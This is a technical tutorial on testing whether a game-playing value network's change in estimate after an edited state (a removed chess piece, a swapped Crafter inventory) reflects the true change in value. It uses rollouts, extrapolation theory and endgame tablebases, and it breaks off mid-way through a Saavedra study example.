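# Checking whether a game-playing critic's value shift on an edited state is real

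## What a critic's value shift says and what would make it right

A critic, also called a value network or value head, is a neural network that takes in a game state and returns one number estimating how well a player will do from there. Programs that learn games by playing them use the critic to guide their training or search, but researchers also use it to measure the effect of changing a state. The network accepts any state in the right format, including states that never came up in play, so a researcher can copy a state, make a single change to the copy and see how much the estimate changes. The changed copy is called the edited state, and the value shift is the critic's estimate on the edited state minus its estimate on the original. For example, if removing a white knight from a chess position lowers the estimate for White from 0.50 to −0.50, the value shift is −1.00, though the knight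 may not actually be worth a full point.

Several recent papers use this kind of subtraction. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a chess piece in a position as the evaluation with the piece minus the evaluation without it, which is the value shift with its sign reversed. It computes more than 12 million such values from classical grandmaster games played in 2023. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) removes pieces in many combinations and averages the effects. Both papers mainly use evaluations from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that combines a small network with a deep search. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) edits the input of a critic on its own in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, where an edit might remove a pickaxe from the player's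 inventory.

The difference between a critic's outputs on the original and edited states can always be computed, but it may reflect only the network and not the game. Whether it reflects the game depends first on what the critic learned to predict.

### What the critic learns to predict

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is the pattern for many board-game critics. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network with two outputs, a list of move probabilities p and a value v. The program plays against itself, scores each finished game as z (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

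l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² pulls the value v towards the game's result z. The term with π pulls the move probabilities towards those a search produced, and c‖θ‖² keeps the weights small. When one state leads to different results in different games, the v with the smallest squared error is the average of those results, so the critic estimates an expected outcome.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which supplies π, grows a tree of likely continuations. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes how the search works. At each step down the tree, it picks the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus for probable moves that it has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new state, the critic evaluates that state, and the search adds the estimate to the average of every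 move on the path. The resulting average for the starting state is its searched value, while the critic's direct estimate of that state is its raw value.

The game results in the loss come from games between particular, imperfect players. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, added random noise to the move probabilities at the root of the tree, and drew its moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them. In matches, it took the most visited move. So v approximates the average result of games between two somewhat erratic copies of the program, which choose their moves differently from the copies that play matches.

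In games that give rewards along the way, the critic predicts a return, the expected sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … of future rewards. The discount factor γ shrinks each reward a little for every step of delay. Naderi and colleagues trained their agent with γ = 0.99. A chess result is the special case with one reward at the end and no discount. Everything below about subtracting values applies to both cases.

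In both cases, training reduces the critic's error on the states it was trained on. On any other state, the critic still outputs a value, but that value is an extrapolation that no result has corrected.

### Three things that go by the name of value

To judge whether a value shift is right, a researcher needs a reference value to treat as the truth for each state, original and edited. There is more than one way to choose these values, and different choices can imply different shifts for the same edit.

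The game-theoretic value of a position is the result when both sides play perfectly. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, call it the minimax value. They point out that in chess it has only three levels (White wins, Black wins, draw) and that neither people nor engines can compute it for most positions. It is known for endgames with up to seven pieces, because programmers have worked backwards from finished positions and stored the value of every such endgame position in a database called a tablebase. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection*, used tablebases to find errors made by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design.

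The policy value is the average return when specified players, usually copies of the agent, play on from the state, and it applies only to those players. Researchers estimate it with rollouts, in which the players finish the game from that state repeatedly until the average return settles.

The game-theoretic value and the policy value can differ widely, as they do in rook and bishop against rook. The ending is generally a draw with best play, but the defence is difficult, and the grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly won it 27 times out of 27. Removing the bishop usually leaves the game-theoretic value unchanged, but the policy value among human players falls from near a win to about level. A critic whose estimate dropped from 0.60 to 0.05 on this edit would have the practical chances roughly right, yet its shift would look baseless when checked against a tablebase. Anderson and colleagues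 note the general case, in which a player chooses between two moves that both lead to drawn positions, one of them much harder for the opponent to hold. They treat the difference as a refinement of the minimax value, which seems right, but a tablebase lookup doesn't capture it.

A change of opponent can even reverse which side an edited position favors. Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) reports blitz games in which the program gave up its queen in return for a knight. After 300 games, many of them against international masters, it had scored over 86%, about +0.72 on AlphaZero's scale. Nobody has solved that starting position, but between two equally strong engines the side without the queen would almost certainly lose. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes how the project trained networks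 for such games, using knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play. A network tuned on those results has a different training target from one trained only on self-play.

Engine scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, are mostly a matter of units, not a third kind of truth. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the score no longer counts material. A lead of 1.00 pawn now means a 50% chance of winning, under a model that the developers fitted to games of Stockfish against itself at 60 seconds a side plus 0.6 seconds a move. The score is therefore close to a policy value for one pair of players at one speed. Against a weak opponent, the FAQ adds, even a negative score could end in a win. Notes from the University at Buffalo point out that centipawns are particular to each program, and that a program may rescale its scores in any way that keeps the moves in the same order.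 Such rescaling doesn't affect which move the program chooses, but it can change a value shift, because a value shift is a difference between two scores.

The formula that Spinnato borrows from the chess site Lichess shows how much this matters. It turns a score of s centipawns into a winning probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 s))

An edit that takes White from +250 to −250 lowers p from 0.72 to 0.28, a shift of −0.43 before rounding. An edit that takes White from +1000 to +500 is also a drop of 500 centipawns, but it lowers p by only 0.11.

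The same flattening may explain an odd result from Tang and colleagues. Their median values were 5.14 pawns for a queen, which the usual tables put at 9 or 10, and 3.77 for a rook, which the tables put at 5. They suspect this happens because the score is calibrated to winning chances. A side already down a knight or bishop is mostly losing, so further losses change the expected result less and less. If they are right, the shift is correct as a change in winning chances but misleading as a measure of material. Since version 16, Stockfish has also reported 200.00 pawns on entering a position that the tablebase lists as won. Removing a piece can therefore bring a position into the tablebase and raise the score from, say, 8 pawns to nearly 200, even though the position was won before and after the edit.

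### Two estimates, two errors

Write s for the original state and s′ for the edited one, v for the critic's estimate and V for the reference value. The value shift is v(s′) − v(s). The true shift is V(s′) − V(s), with the same reference on both states and in the same units. Let e(s) = v(s) − V(s) be the critic's error on a state. Then

[v(s′) − v(s)] − [V(s′) − V(s)] = e(s′) − e(s)

The error in the shift is the critic's error on the edited state minus its error on the original. This is true by arithmetic for any network, but people who work with edited states easily forget it because they suspect only the unfamiliar edited state.

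In the missing-knight example, with invented numbers, the critic's estimate fell from 0.50 to −0.50, a shift of −1.00. If long runs of rollouts put the policy value at 0.30 before the edit and −0.40 after it, the true shift is −0.70, so the critic overstated the effect of losing the knight by 0.30. Its error was 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 on the original state and −0.50 − (−0.40) = −0.10 on the edited state. The error in the shift is the difference between the two, −0.10 − 0.20 = −0.30, and two thirds of it comes from the original state. A researcher who checked only the edited state would have found an error of −0.10 and judged the shift nearly right.

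If the critic instead returns −0.20 on the edited state and everything else stays the same, both of its estimates are too high by 0.20. These errors cancel in the subtraction, so its shift of −0.70 equals the true shift.

The critic's errors on the original and edited states can partly cancel because the two states are almost the same. A critic that overrates White's attack in one will often overrate it in the other, and subtracting the two values removes the shared part of the error. This is a decent reason to trust shifts more than the values themselves. It doesn't hold when the edit removes what caused the error, such as the knight that led the attack, or produces a state unlike anything in training. If the errors have opposite signs, errors of up to 0.20 on each state can make the shift wrong by up to 0.40.

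Reference scores have errors too, and subtracting one score from another also subtracts their errors. Spinnato gave Stockfish five seconds for the original position and a tenth of a second for each edited one. The shorter limit is understandable with up to 10,000 edited positions per board, but the difference between the two scores would reflect both the edit and the shorter search.

With a true shift in hand, a comparison can come out in the ways below. The numbers are again invented.

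| Outcome | Value shift | True shift | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move and agree | −0.70 | −0.70 | The shift is right, though both estimates may share an error |
| Only the critic moves | −0.70 | 0.00 | The edit changed the network's output and not the player's prospects |
| Only the truth moves | 0.00 | −0.70 | The critic misses a real difference |
| Both move the same way by different amounts | −1.00 | −0.70 | The direction is usable, the size is not |
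| Both move in opposite directions | +0.20 | −0.70 | The critic ranks the two states the wrong way round |

A critic's output always changes at least slightly, so "moves" needs a threshold, which is better set before looking at the results. The row an edit belongs in also depends on the reference. The rook-and-bishop edit belongs in the first or fourth row if the reference is a set of human games, and in the second if it is a tablebase. Some tests cannot distinguish between certain rows. For example, Naderi and colleagues check whether the critic puts edited states in the expected order, and a shift of the right sign passes whatever its size.

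The row where the true value changes but the critic's estimate does not deserves more attention than it tends to get. People tend to check large shifts, but few use a solver to check a shift near zero, because it looks like evidence that the feature does not matter. A study that verifies only its large shifts will catch the critic's false alarms but miss all of these cases.

### What kind of state the edit makes

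Some edits produce illegal positions. In a position from the rapid tiebreak of the 2023 world championship, which Tang and colleagues reproduce, Black's rook on g6 shields the king on h7 from a white piece on e4. Removing the rook with White to move would let White capture the king. The edit has no true value shift, because the rules do not define play from such a position. Tang and colleagues skip these cases. Spinnato first tries giving the move to the other side, and if the position is still illegal, he enters 0.5, the value of a draw. Both repairs let his calculation continue, but changing the turn is a second edit, and the 0.5 comes from neither the engine nor the game. Stockfish may crash on an illegal position, which reveals the problem, but a bare network still returns a normal-looking value.

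Other edited states are legal but unreachable. Suppose White has doubled pawns and Black has lost a single piece. A pawn changes file only by capturing, so a White pawn must have captured the missing piece. An edit that puts the piece back creates a position that no game can produce. The position is unfamiliar to the critic, but it still has a definite game-theoretic value and policy value. The rules of chess mostly govern what can happen next, so players can start from any legal position, even one that no game could reach.

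States that are reachable but rare are harder to recognise. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) gives the code for the ordinary starting position without the white knight on b1. This position can be reached in four moves a side, although it looks as if only an editor could make it. After 1. Nc3 Nf6 2. Nd5 Nxd5 3. Nf3 Nf6 4. Ng1 Ng8, every remaining piece is back on its starting square and it is White's move. No competent player would choose these moves, so the position will hardly ever appear in the training games of a program that learns from its own competent play.

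What counts as the state also depends on the network's input. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero's chess network receives the current board, the seven boards before it, the castling rights, the number of moves played and the number of moves without progress. The starting arrangement without a knight can be reached in a game, but not with the counters at zero, so that input is unreachable. Someone who removes a knight in the middle of a game also has to decide whether to remove it from the earlier boards. If it stays on them, the input shows a piece vanishing without a capture, and if it is removed from all eight boards, any move it made in that stretch becomes a turn in which no piece moved. "Everything else held fixed" can mean either edit, and the two inputs may get different values.

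Many edits lead to common states. When an edit adds or removes a pawn in a rook ending, for example, the critic has usually trained on plenty of games with both kinds of position. It can still be wrong, but its errors are like those it makes in ordinary play, so a test on unedited games gives a fair idea of their size. How common a state is depends on the training games, not the rules. The starting position without the b1 knight almost never occurs in normal chess, but it begins every training game for a network that learned from knight odds.

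## Why a critic can misjudge an edited state

Game results correct a critic only on its training states, so many functions can fit those states equally well and still disagree elsewhere. The function the critic learns depends on the network's architecture, initial weights and training method as well as on the games. This difference between functions hardly matters on states like those in training, but it can account for the whole value shift on an edited state.

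AlphaZero's search reaches only a small part of any large game. As Grupen and colleagues point out, the network therefore has to generalise to the states the search skipped. In their tests, the network's value errors were largest on states it had seldom or never visited.

The true policy value of any state is the average of the values one move later, weighted by the probability of each move. If a critic satisfied this rule everywhere and gave finished games their actual results, it would be right on edited states too, because the correct values would carry back from the end of the game one move at a time. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network, the loss doesn't explicitly impose this rule. On two groups of puzzles, the draw probability the network estimated directly was 6.2 and 8.0 percentage points higher than the one implied by its estimates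 one move later. These gaps are modest, but the loss does nothing to keep them modest on states outside the training games.

### Two features that always occur together

Suppose a key and a lantern in a game always lie in the same chest. Let x₁ be 1 if the player holds the key and x₂ be 1 if the player holds the lantern. Only the key affects the result, so the true value equals x₁. Every training state is either (0,0), with value 0, or (1,1), with value 1.

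The simplest critic is v = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its output is 0 on (0,0) whatever the weights, and w₁ + w₂ on (1,1), so any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. The weights (1, 0) are correct, (0, 1) give all the credit to the lantern, and (3, −2) treat the lantern as harmful. A common way to choose among perfect fits is to minimize w₁² + w₂². Substituting w₂ = 1 − w₁ gives 2w₁² − 2w₁ + 1, which is lowest at w₁ = 0.5. The critic therefore splits the credit equally, and changing either input alone from 0 to 1 raises its value by 0.5.

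| Edit | Value shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|
| Add the lantern only, (0,0) to (0,1) | +0.5 | 0 |
| Remove the lantern only, (1,1) to (1,0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Add the key only, (0,0) to (1,0) | +0.5 | +1 |
| Remove the key only, (1,1) to (0,1) | −0.5 | −1 |
| Add both, (0,0) to (1,1) | +1 | +1 |

The critic is exactly right on every state it trained on and on the one edit that turns one training state into the other. It is wrong by 0.5 on the remaining edits. A researcher who edited only the key would find a shift with the right sign and might stop checking. Another who ranked the two items by the size of their shifts would call them equally valuable.

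Gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches the same weights if it starts from zero. The only training state that produces an error has equal inputs, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays at its starting value. Training that starts from 0.3 and −0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3, and swapping the starting weights swaps the final ones. Both critics fit the games perfectly, but the shift for removing the lantern is −0.3 in one and −0.7 in the other, only because their random starting weights differed.

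A deeper network doesn't remove the problem. Swapping the two inputs leaves the training data unchanged, so if the network's random initialization treats both inputs alike, its average output over many initializations is the same for (1,0) and (0,1). The true values are 1 and 0, so the errors of that average output on the two states add up to at least 1.

More games of the same kind don't help either. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a limit on how well any test can tell two candidate functions apart from training data. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the functions on the training inputs, n the number of observations and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For at least one of the two functions, the probability of identifying it correctly is no more than

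Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 observations, ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the limit is Φ(0.5), or 69%. For the key and the lantern ε is zero, so the limit is 50%, a coin toss, for any number of games. The proof assumes normally distributed noise, which game results only roughly resemble, but the coin toss doesn't depend on that assumption, because the two functions would produce identical data.

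The same paper shows that a network's test score inside one range doesn't indicate how well it will do outside that range. Between −π and π, sin(x) and a certain polynomial differ by less than 1.1%, but they diverge beyond that range. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on the sine, and its error was 0.3% inside the range and 155.9% between π and 3π. When they gave a network of the same design sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x, the error was 0.3% in both ranges. The second network did better outside because its designers had supplied the right structure.

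Training states in which the two features come apart do help, though perhaps less than one would expect. If a fraction q of the training states have the key without the lantern, the weights (1, 0) become the only perfect fit. But many losses, AlphaZero's included, also penalise large weights, and that penalty pulls the two weights back towards equality. With a penalty of strength c, and with the fit on (1,1) held exact, the best weight for the key is

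w₁ = (q + c) / (q + 2c)

The lantern's share is 1/3 when q equals c and falls to 1/12 when q is ten times c. A few exceptions among millions of training states may not be enough to correct the critic.

Naderi and colleagues describe what looks like a real case in Crafter, a game that pays a reward of 1 the first time a player completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe. Their agent has no memory, and they conclude that its critic uses the inventory to estimate how many rewards remain. When they swapped inventories between early and late states, the late-game inventory lowered the critic's value estimate in both kinds of state for 89.1% of episode pairs. This is sensible in ordinary play, because a player with a pickaxe has already collected the reward for making it. But if a researcher adds the pickaxe to the inventory, the player can still earn that reward and also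 has the tool needed to mine iron. The true value could easily rise even though the critic's estimate falls.

Whether the edit truly raises or lowers the state's value depends on who plays from there. A player who knew about the edit would make a second pickaxe for the reward. The trained agent chooses its actions based on the same inventory and might not make one, in which case the state's value under its own policy could fall as well.

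### What theory predicts about unfamiliar inputs

Much of the theory here rests on the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. The kernel Θ(x, x′) is a number that measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In an idealised network with infinitely wide layers, trained to convergence in very small steps, the average output over random starts has a closed form, which Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, state as

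v(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y

Here X is the list of training inputs and Y the list of their targets. Subtracting the estimate for the original state s from that for the edited state s′ gives the value shift:

v(s′) − v(s) = [Θ(s′, X) − Θ(s, X)] Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y

An edit changes the critic's estimate only by changing the state's similarity to the training states. For the linear critic above, the kernel that measures this similarity is the dot product. The training state (1,1) has a similarity of 2 to itself and 1 to (1,0), so the estimate for (1,0) is 1 ÷ 2 × 1 = 0.5, as before. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses a related kernel to predict that extrapolation fails when an input moves in directions the training data doesn't cover. With the key and the lantern, that direction is (1, −1), meaning more of one item and less of the other, and every single-item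 edit moves the state partly along it.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies how networks built from ReLU units behave on inputs far from their training data. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The paper proves that when a two-layer ReLU network is trained with squared loss in the NTK regime, its output approaches a straight line along any ray from the origin. In experiments with other depths and widths, outputs became almost perfectly linear soon after the inputs left the range of the training data.

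A critic that extrapolates linearly beyond its training data would produce false shifts that grow in proportion to the edit. Suppose each unit of wood, up to five, adds 0.05 to a player's expected return and further units add nothing. A researcher who raises the wood from 5 to 50 might then see a shift of +2.25 when the true shift is zero. Chess critics usually squeeze their output into the range from −1 to 1, so linear growth in their earlier layers would appear as an estimate close to a certain win or loss. Linear extrapolation is much more relevant to edits of counts and clocks than to edits of pieces, because removing a knight only changes a few inputs from 1 to 0, which doesn't move the state far in any direction.

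Xu and colleagues also proved that a network extrapolates a linear function correctly if its training data extend in every direction. The proof doesn't cover cases where one input stays constant throughout training or the data leave out some directions, and errors in their experiments were much larger in those cases. They suggest this is one reason accidental correlations do harm, such as when every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert. A chess network trained only on games without the b1 knight would have the same problem with an edit that puts the knight back.

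Later work has narrowed the claim about straight lines. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) caution that people often overstate its scope, since the theorem is about ReLU networks. A GELU unit, which is smoother, becomes linear on one side and flattens to zero on the other. This suggests that a GELU network would level off in one direction, but the output of the one they measured diverged in both. Ziomek and colleagues found that network design can remove the growth. In the NTK setting, a single layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, keeps the average output within a finite bound on every input. In their small experiments, networks with layer normalisation levelled off, while ordinary networks continued the local trend.

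That bound is too loose to be much use in judging a critic's accuracy. It grows with the number of training examples, so for a critic trained on millions of states it would be far wider than the range of possible results. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that some networks with layer normalisation can reach the lowest possible training loss with weights that give arbitrarily large outputs on other inputs. Low training loss alone therefore doesn't guarantee stability, which comes from how gradient descent reaches its solution.

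In large image and text networks, outputs often drift towards a constant instead as inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this tendency in tests on eight datasets, reported in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. The constant was close to the best prediction a network could make while ignoring its input. For a critic trained with squared error, that would be the average return in training. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each action, where naming the correct class out of ten earned +1, naming a wrong one earned −4 and abstaining earned 0. Without the image, naming any class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, and the predictions for every class moved towards −3.5 as the researchers added noise to the images.

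One proposed explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the network's later layers, so its constant terms determine most of the output. Measurements and a proof for a simplified classifier support this explanation, but there are exceptions, including images altered specifically to fool the network.

If an irrelevant edit pulls a critic's estimate toward the average result in training, the size and direction of the false shift depend on the original estimate. Suppose that average is 0 and the edit pulls the estimate 30% of the way there. A winning position at 0.80 drops to 0.56, a shift of −0.24, and a losing one at −0.80 rises to −0.56, a shift of +0.24, so the same edit looks harmful in the first position and helpful in the second. The estimate for a level position barely changes, so an edit tested only in level positions could appear not to distort the critic's estimates.

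Drift towards the average could explain part of the Crafter result. Estimates there are high at the start of an episode and near zero later, so the average lies in between. If a swapped inventory only made both states unfamiliar, the early state's estimate would fall towards the average and the late state's would rise towards it. Naderi and colleagues counted those two changes as success. Their test records only the order of the estimates, so the 89.1% can't distinguish a critic that uses inventory to measure progress from one that drifts. Drift is a weaker explanation for another of their experiments, in which the critic rated a diamond together with the iron pickaxe needed to mine it above the three other combinations in 95.61% of cases. A pull towards the average gives no reason to expect that combination to rank highest. The sizes of the changes would also help distinguish the two explanations,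 since drift can move an estimate to the average but not past it.

It isn't clear which of the two patterns a critic should follow on a typical edit. Chess inputs have many dimensions, as images do, but removing a piece leaves nearly all of the input intact, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed whole images or swapped one kind of picture for another. They left Q-learning, a common way of training critics, to future work. The theory for critics that train on their own later estimates is newer. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud (2026) extends the NTK to that case, with experiments on a small grid world, and believes this is the first such extension.

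### Errors that play never corrects

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, have dealt with unreliable critics for years. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem extrapolation error. The critic in their setting is a function Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s. Its training target is

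r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward, s′ is here the next state and π(s′) is the action the current agent would take there. If the recorded data contain no such action in that state, the critic's extrapolation becomes part of the target for a state and action that the data do contain.

False values can spread this way to familiar states. Fujimoto and colleagues trained an agent to control a simulated hopping robot using the same data that a second agent was collecting and learning from at the same time. The first agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. When the training data were recordings of an expert, the estimates diverged. A year later, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported unstable estimates on Atari games too. For a critic trained like this, the estimate on the unedited state also needs checking. AlphaZero's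 critic is less prone to this problem because its training targets are the results of finished games.

Extrapolation error can be positive or negative, but an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick one the critic overrates. Normal training partly corrects this, because the agent tries the action, gets a lower return than the critic estimated, and learns from the difference. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset never gets that feedback, and neither does a self-playing program on an edited position that no sequence of moves can reach, however long it trains.

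A researcher who tries many edits and reports the largest shift makes the same kind of selection. If 100 edits all have a true shift of zero, and their estimated shifts have independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.10, the largest estimated shift will average about +0.25. Anyone who chooses examples this way needs to check their shifts against a reference value and should expect most of them to shrink.

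Several papers from 2025 try to limit the critic's errors by staying near the data. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, for infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks, a bound on how far the critic's value can change when an action moves a small distance from a recorded one. The bound gives some support to small edits of continuous quantities, but it doesn't show that the change in value is correct, and adding or removing a chess piece isn't a small distance in any obvious sense. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) applies the result about straight lines to actions outside the permitted range. Such actions closely resemble illegal edited positions, since no experience could supply a result for either.

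### Inputs that contradict themselves

The rules of chess link the pieces on the board to the rest of AlphaZero's input, such as the earlier boards and the castling rights. An edit that changes only the current board can therefore produce an input that describes an impossible game. For example, the edited board may contradict the half-move clock, which counts moves by either side since the last capture or pawn move. A player can claim a draw when the clock reaches 100.

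In a position with the halfmove clock at 80, a researcher might delete a black knight from the current board but leave it on the previous one. Comparing the two boards suggests that White captured the knight on the last move. But a capture would have reset the clock to zero and left a white piece on the knight's square, which is empty. Each part of the input is ordinary by itself, but in training, a knight that had just disappeared always came with a reset clock and a capturing piece, and the next move was often a recapture. A critic that had learned this could treat the deletion as half of an exchange and underestimate the loss of the knight.

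Castling rights cause a similar problem. White can have the right to castle kingside only if the king is on e1 and a rook is on h1. If an edit removes the rook but leaves the right in place, a critic that uses the right as a sign of king safety may still credit White with a safe king. Removing the right along with the rook fixes the input, and the value shift then correctly includes the loss of castling.

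Designers include earlier boards partly because a single Go board doesn't show whether the ko rule applies. This rule forbids a player to recapture at once in a way that repeats the previous position. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the earlier boards let AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, detect ko situations and also infer the trajectory of play. Inferring the trajectory is risky for edited states because they have no trajectory of their own.

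Chess puzzles also lack the earlier boards, since they usually come as a single position. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained their version of AlphaZero to handle this by randomly removing earlier boards during training, with a probability of 0.2. They also tried varying the half-move clock, which helped on one set of puzzles. With a network trained to accept missing history, a researcher can leave out the earlier boards for both the original and the edited state. Leaving them out for only the edited state would add a second difference between the inputs, besides the edit itself.

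For a network without such training, every way of filling in the history has some flaw, but trying more than one takes little compute. Apart from the rules on repetition, the history has no effect on the game-theoretic value of a chess position. If deleting the knight gives a shift of −0.70 with one history and −0.50 with another, at least one of them is wrong by 0.10 or more. Agreement between the shifts is weaker evidence that they are right, because both inputs contain the same unfamiliar arrangement of pieces.

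## Exact answers from solved games and endgame tablebases

For some small games, and for the last stage of some larger ones, programs have calculated the result of perfect play from every position. A researcher can look up the original and edited states and subtract one result from the other to get the exact shift in value. This is the strictest check, but it works only for those positions. The results also assume perfect play, and the critic may have learned from players who play differently.

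### Solving a game backwards

*Learning to Play* (2026) describes the usual method, retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works back. For a chess endgame, the program goes through these steps:

1. List every legal position with the chosen pieces, with White to move and with Black to move.
2. Mark each checkmate as lost for the player to move and each stalemate as drawn.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
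4. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. Whatever is still unmarked is a draw.

Captures and promotions lead to endgames with different pieces, so the program solves those endgames first. Let T(s, a) be the position after move a in position s, and let v*(s) be 1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss for the player to move. The finished table then satisfies

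v*(s) = max over a of −v*(T(s, a))

in every position where the game isn't over. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. Unlike a critic's training, this rule covers rare positions exactly as it does common ones. That makes the table suitable for judging edited states.

Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, sets out the standard levels at which a game can be solved. A game is ultra-weakly solved when the result of the starting position is known, weakly solved when a strategy that achieves this result from the start is also known, and strongly solved when the best play is known from every legal position. Edited states need a strong solution, because an edit can easily create a position that a weak solution doesn't cover. But Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, count only positions that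 can arise through legal play from the start, so a strong solution in their sense would leave out edited positions that no game can reach.

Some games are small enough for a solver to work out a position on demand, without a stored table. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) uses such a solver, which is public, for Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid of six rows and seven columns and try to line up four.

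### What a chess tablebase covers

Chess tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. If an edit removes a piece from an eight-piece position, they give an exact value for the edited position but not for the original, so they can't give the true shift. In most middlegame edits, both positions have too many pieces for a tablebase.

Within the limit, coverage is broad. Haque and colleagues listed the positions of an endgame by requiring that each side have one king, that no pawn be on the first or last rank, and that the player to move be unable to capture the enemy king. None of these conditions depends on how the position arose, so their list includes positions that no game could produce.

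Castling rights are part of the state and need separate attention. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller switched off castling and en passant captures in all their test positions. A researcher who does this for the tablebase should also do it in the critic's input, or the two will evaluate different positions.

The fifty-move rule, which allows a draw once the halfmove clock reaches 100, causes similar trouble. Tablebases store different distances in plies, or single moves by either side, and only some of them take the rule into account:

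- Depth to mate (DTM) is the number of plies to checkmate if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser the longest.
- Depth to zeroing (DTZ) is the number of plies to the next capture or pawn move, which resets the count.
- DTZ50 is the same distance with the fifty-move rule in force.

Suppose White has a winning position but needs 30 plies before the next capture or pawn move. White wins if the halfmove clock stands at 0, but if it stands at 80, the count reaches 100 first and Black claims a draw. An edit that resets the clock from 80 to 0 would raise the true value from 0 to +1 without changing a piece. Sadmine and colleagues set the clock to 0 everywhere, which is a sensible default for edited pairs too, provided the network is given the same clock value as the tablebase.

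Lookups take little processor time. Haque and colleagues needed about 36 hours of it to look up and store more than two million positions with a queen on each side, or roughly 0.06 seconds per position. A study of value shifts needs only two lookups per edit.

### From win, draw and loss to the critic's scale

The natural mapping scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, from one fixed player's point of view. The true shift is then −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2. Many critics and solvers report values for the player to move, so the researcher has to reverse the sign when that player is the fixed player's opponent.

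Some solvers also return scores that are not game values. The Connect Four solver that Kong and colleagues use gives higher scores to faster wins, so an edit that lowers the score from 18 to 2 only makes the win slower, and the true shift in value is zero. Keeping only the sign of the score removes the effect of speed.

There are two common ways to compare a critic's fractional output with an exact result. One is to subtract the exact value from the critic's. If an edit raises the exact value by 1 and the critic's estimate by 0.60, the error in the shift is −0.40. The other is to round each estimate to a win, draw or loss, for example with boundaries at ±0.5. Rounding gives simpler counts, but it turns a tiny change from 0.49 to 0.51 into a full step from draw to win and hides a large change from −0.45 to 0.45. Subtraction seems better for shifts, with the rounded result as a supplement.

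A single value can also stand for different forecasts, since 0 can mean either a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing. Later versions of Leela Chess Zero have an extra output that gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so the researcher can check how much probability the network gave to the correct result in each state. This would reveal an edit that changed a confident forecast of a draw into equal chances of winning and losing, even though the value shift was zero.

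### An edit that adds material and throws away the win

The Saavedra study is one of the best-known composed endings in chess. Near its end, White promotes a pawn to a rook on c8. White's king is on c2, Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d4, and it is Black's move. The edit replaces the new rook with a queen, which almost every player would choose by default. Both positions are legal and can be reached in one move from the same position.

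With the rook on c8, White threatens to check on a8. Black's king would have no escape, and Black could only block with the rook on a4, where White would capture it with checkmate. Black can prevent this by playing the rook to a4 at once. White then moves the king to b3, which attacks Black's rook and threatens checkmate by moving White's rook to c1. Black can't meet both threats without giving up the rook. Other defences lose the rook or allow mate sooner, so White wins and the value for White is +1.

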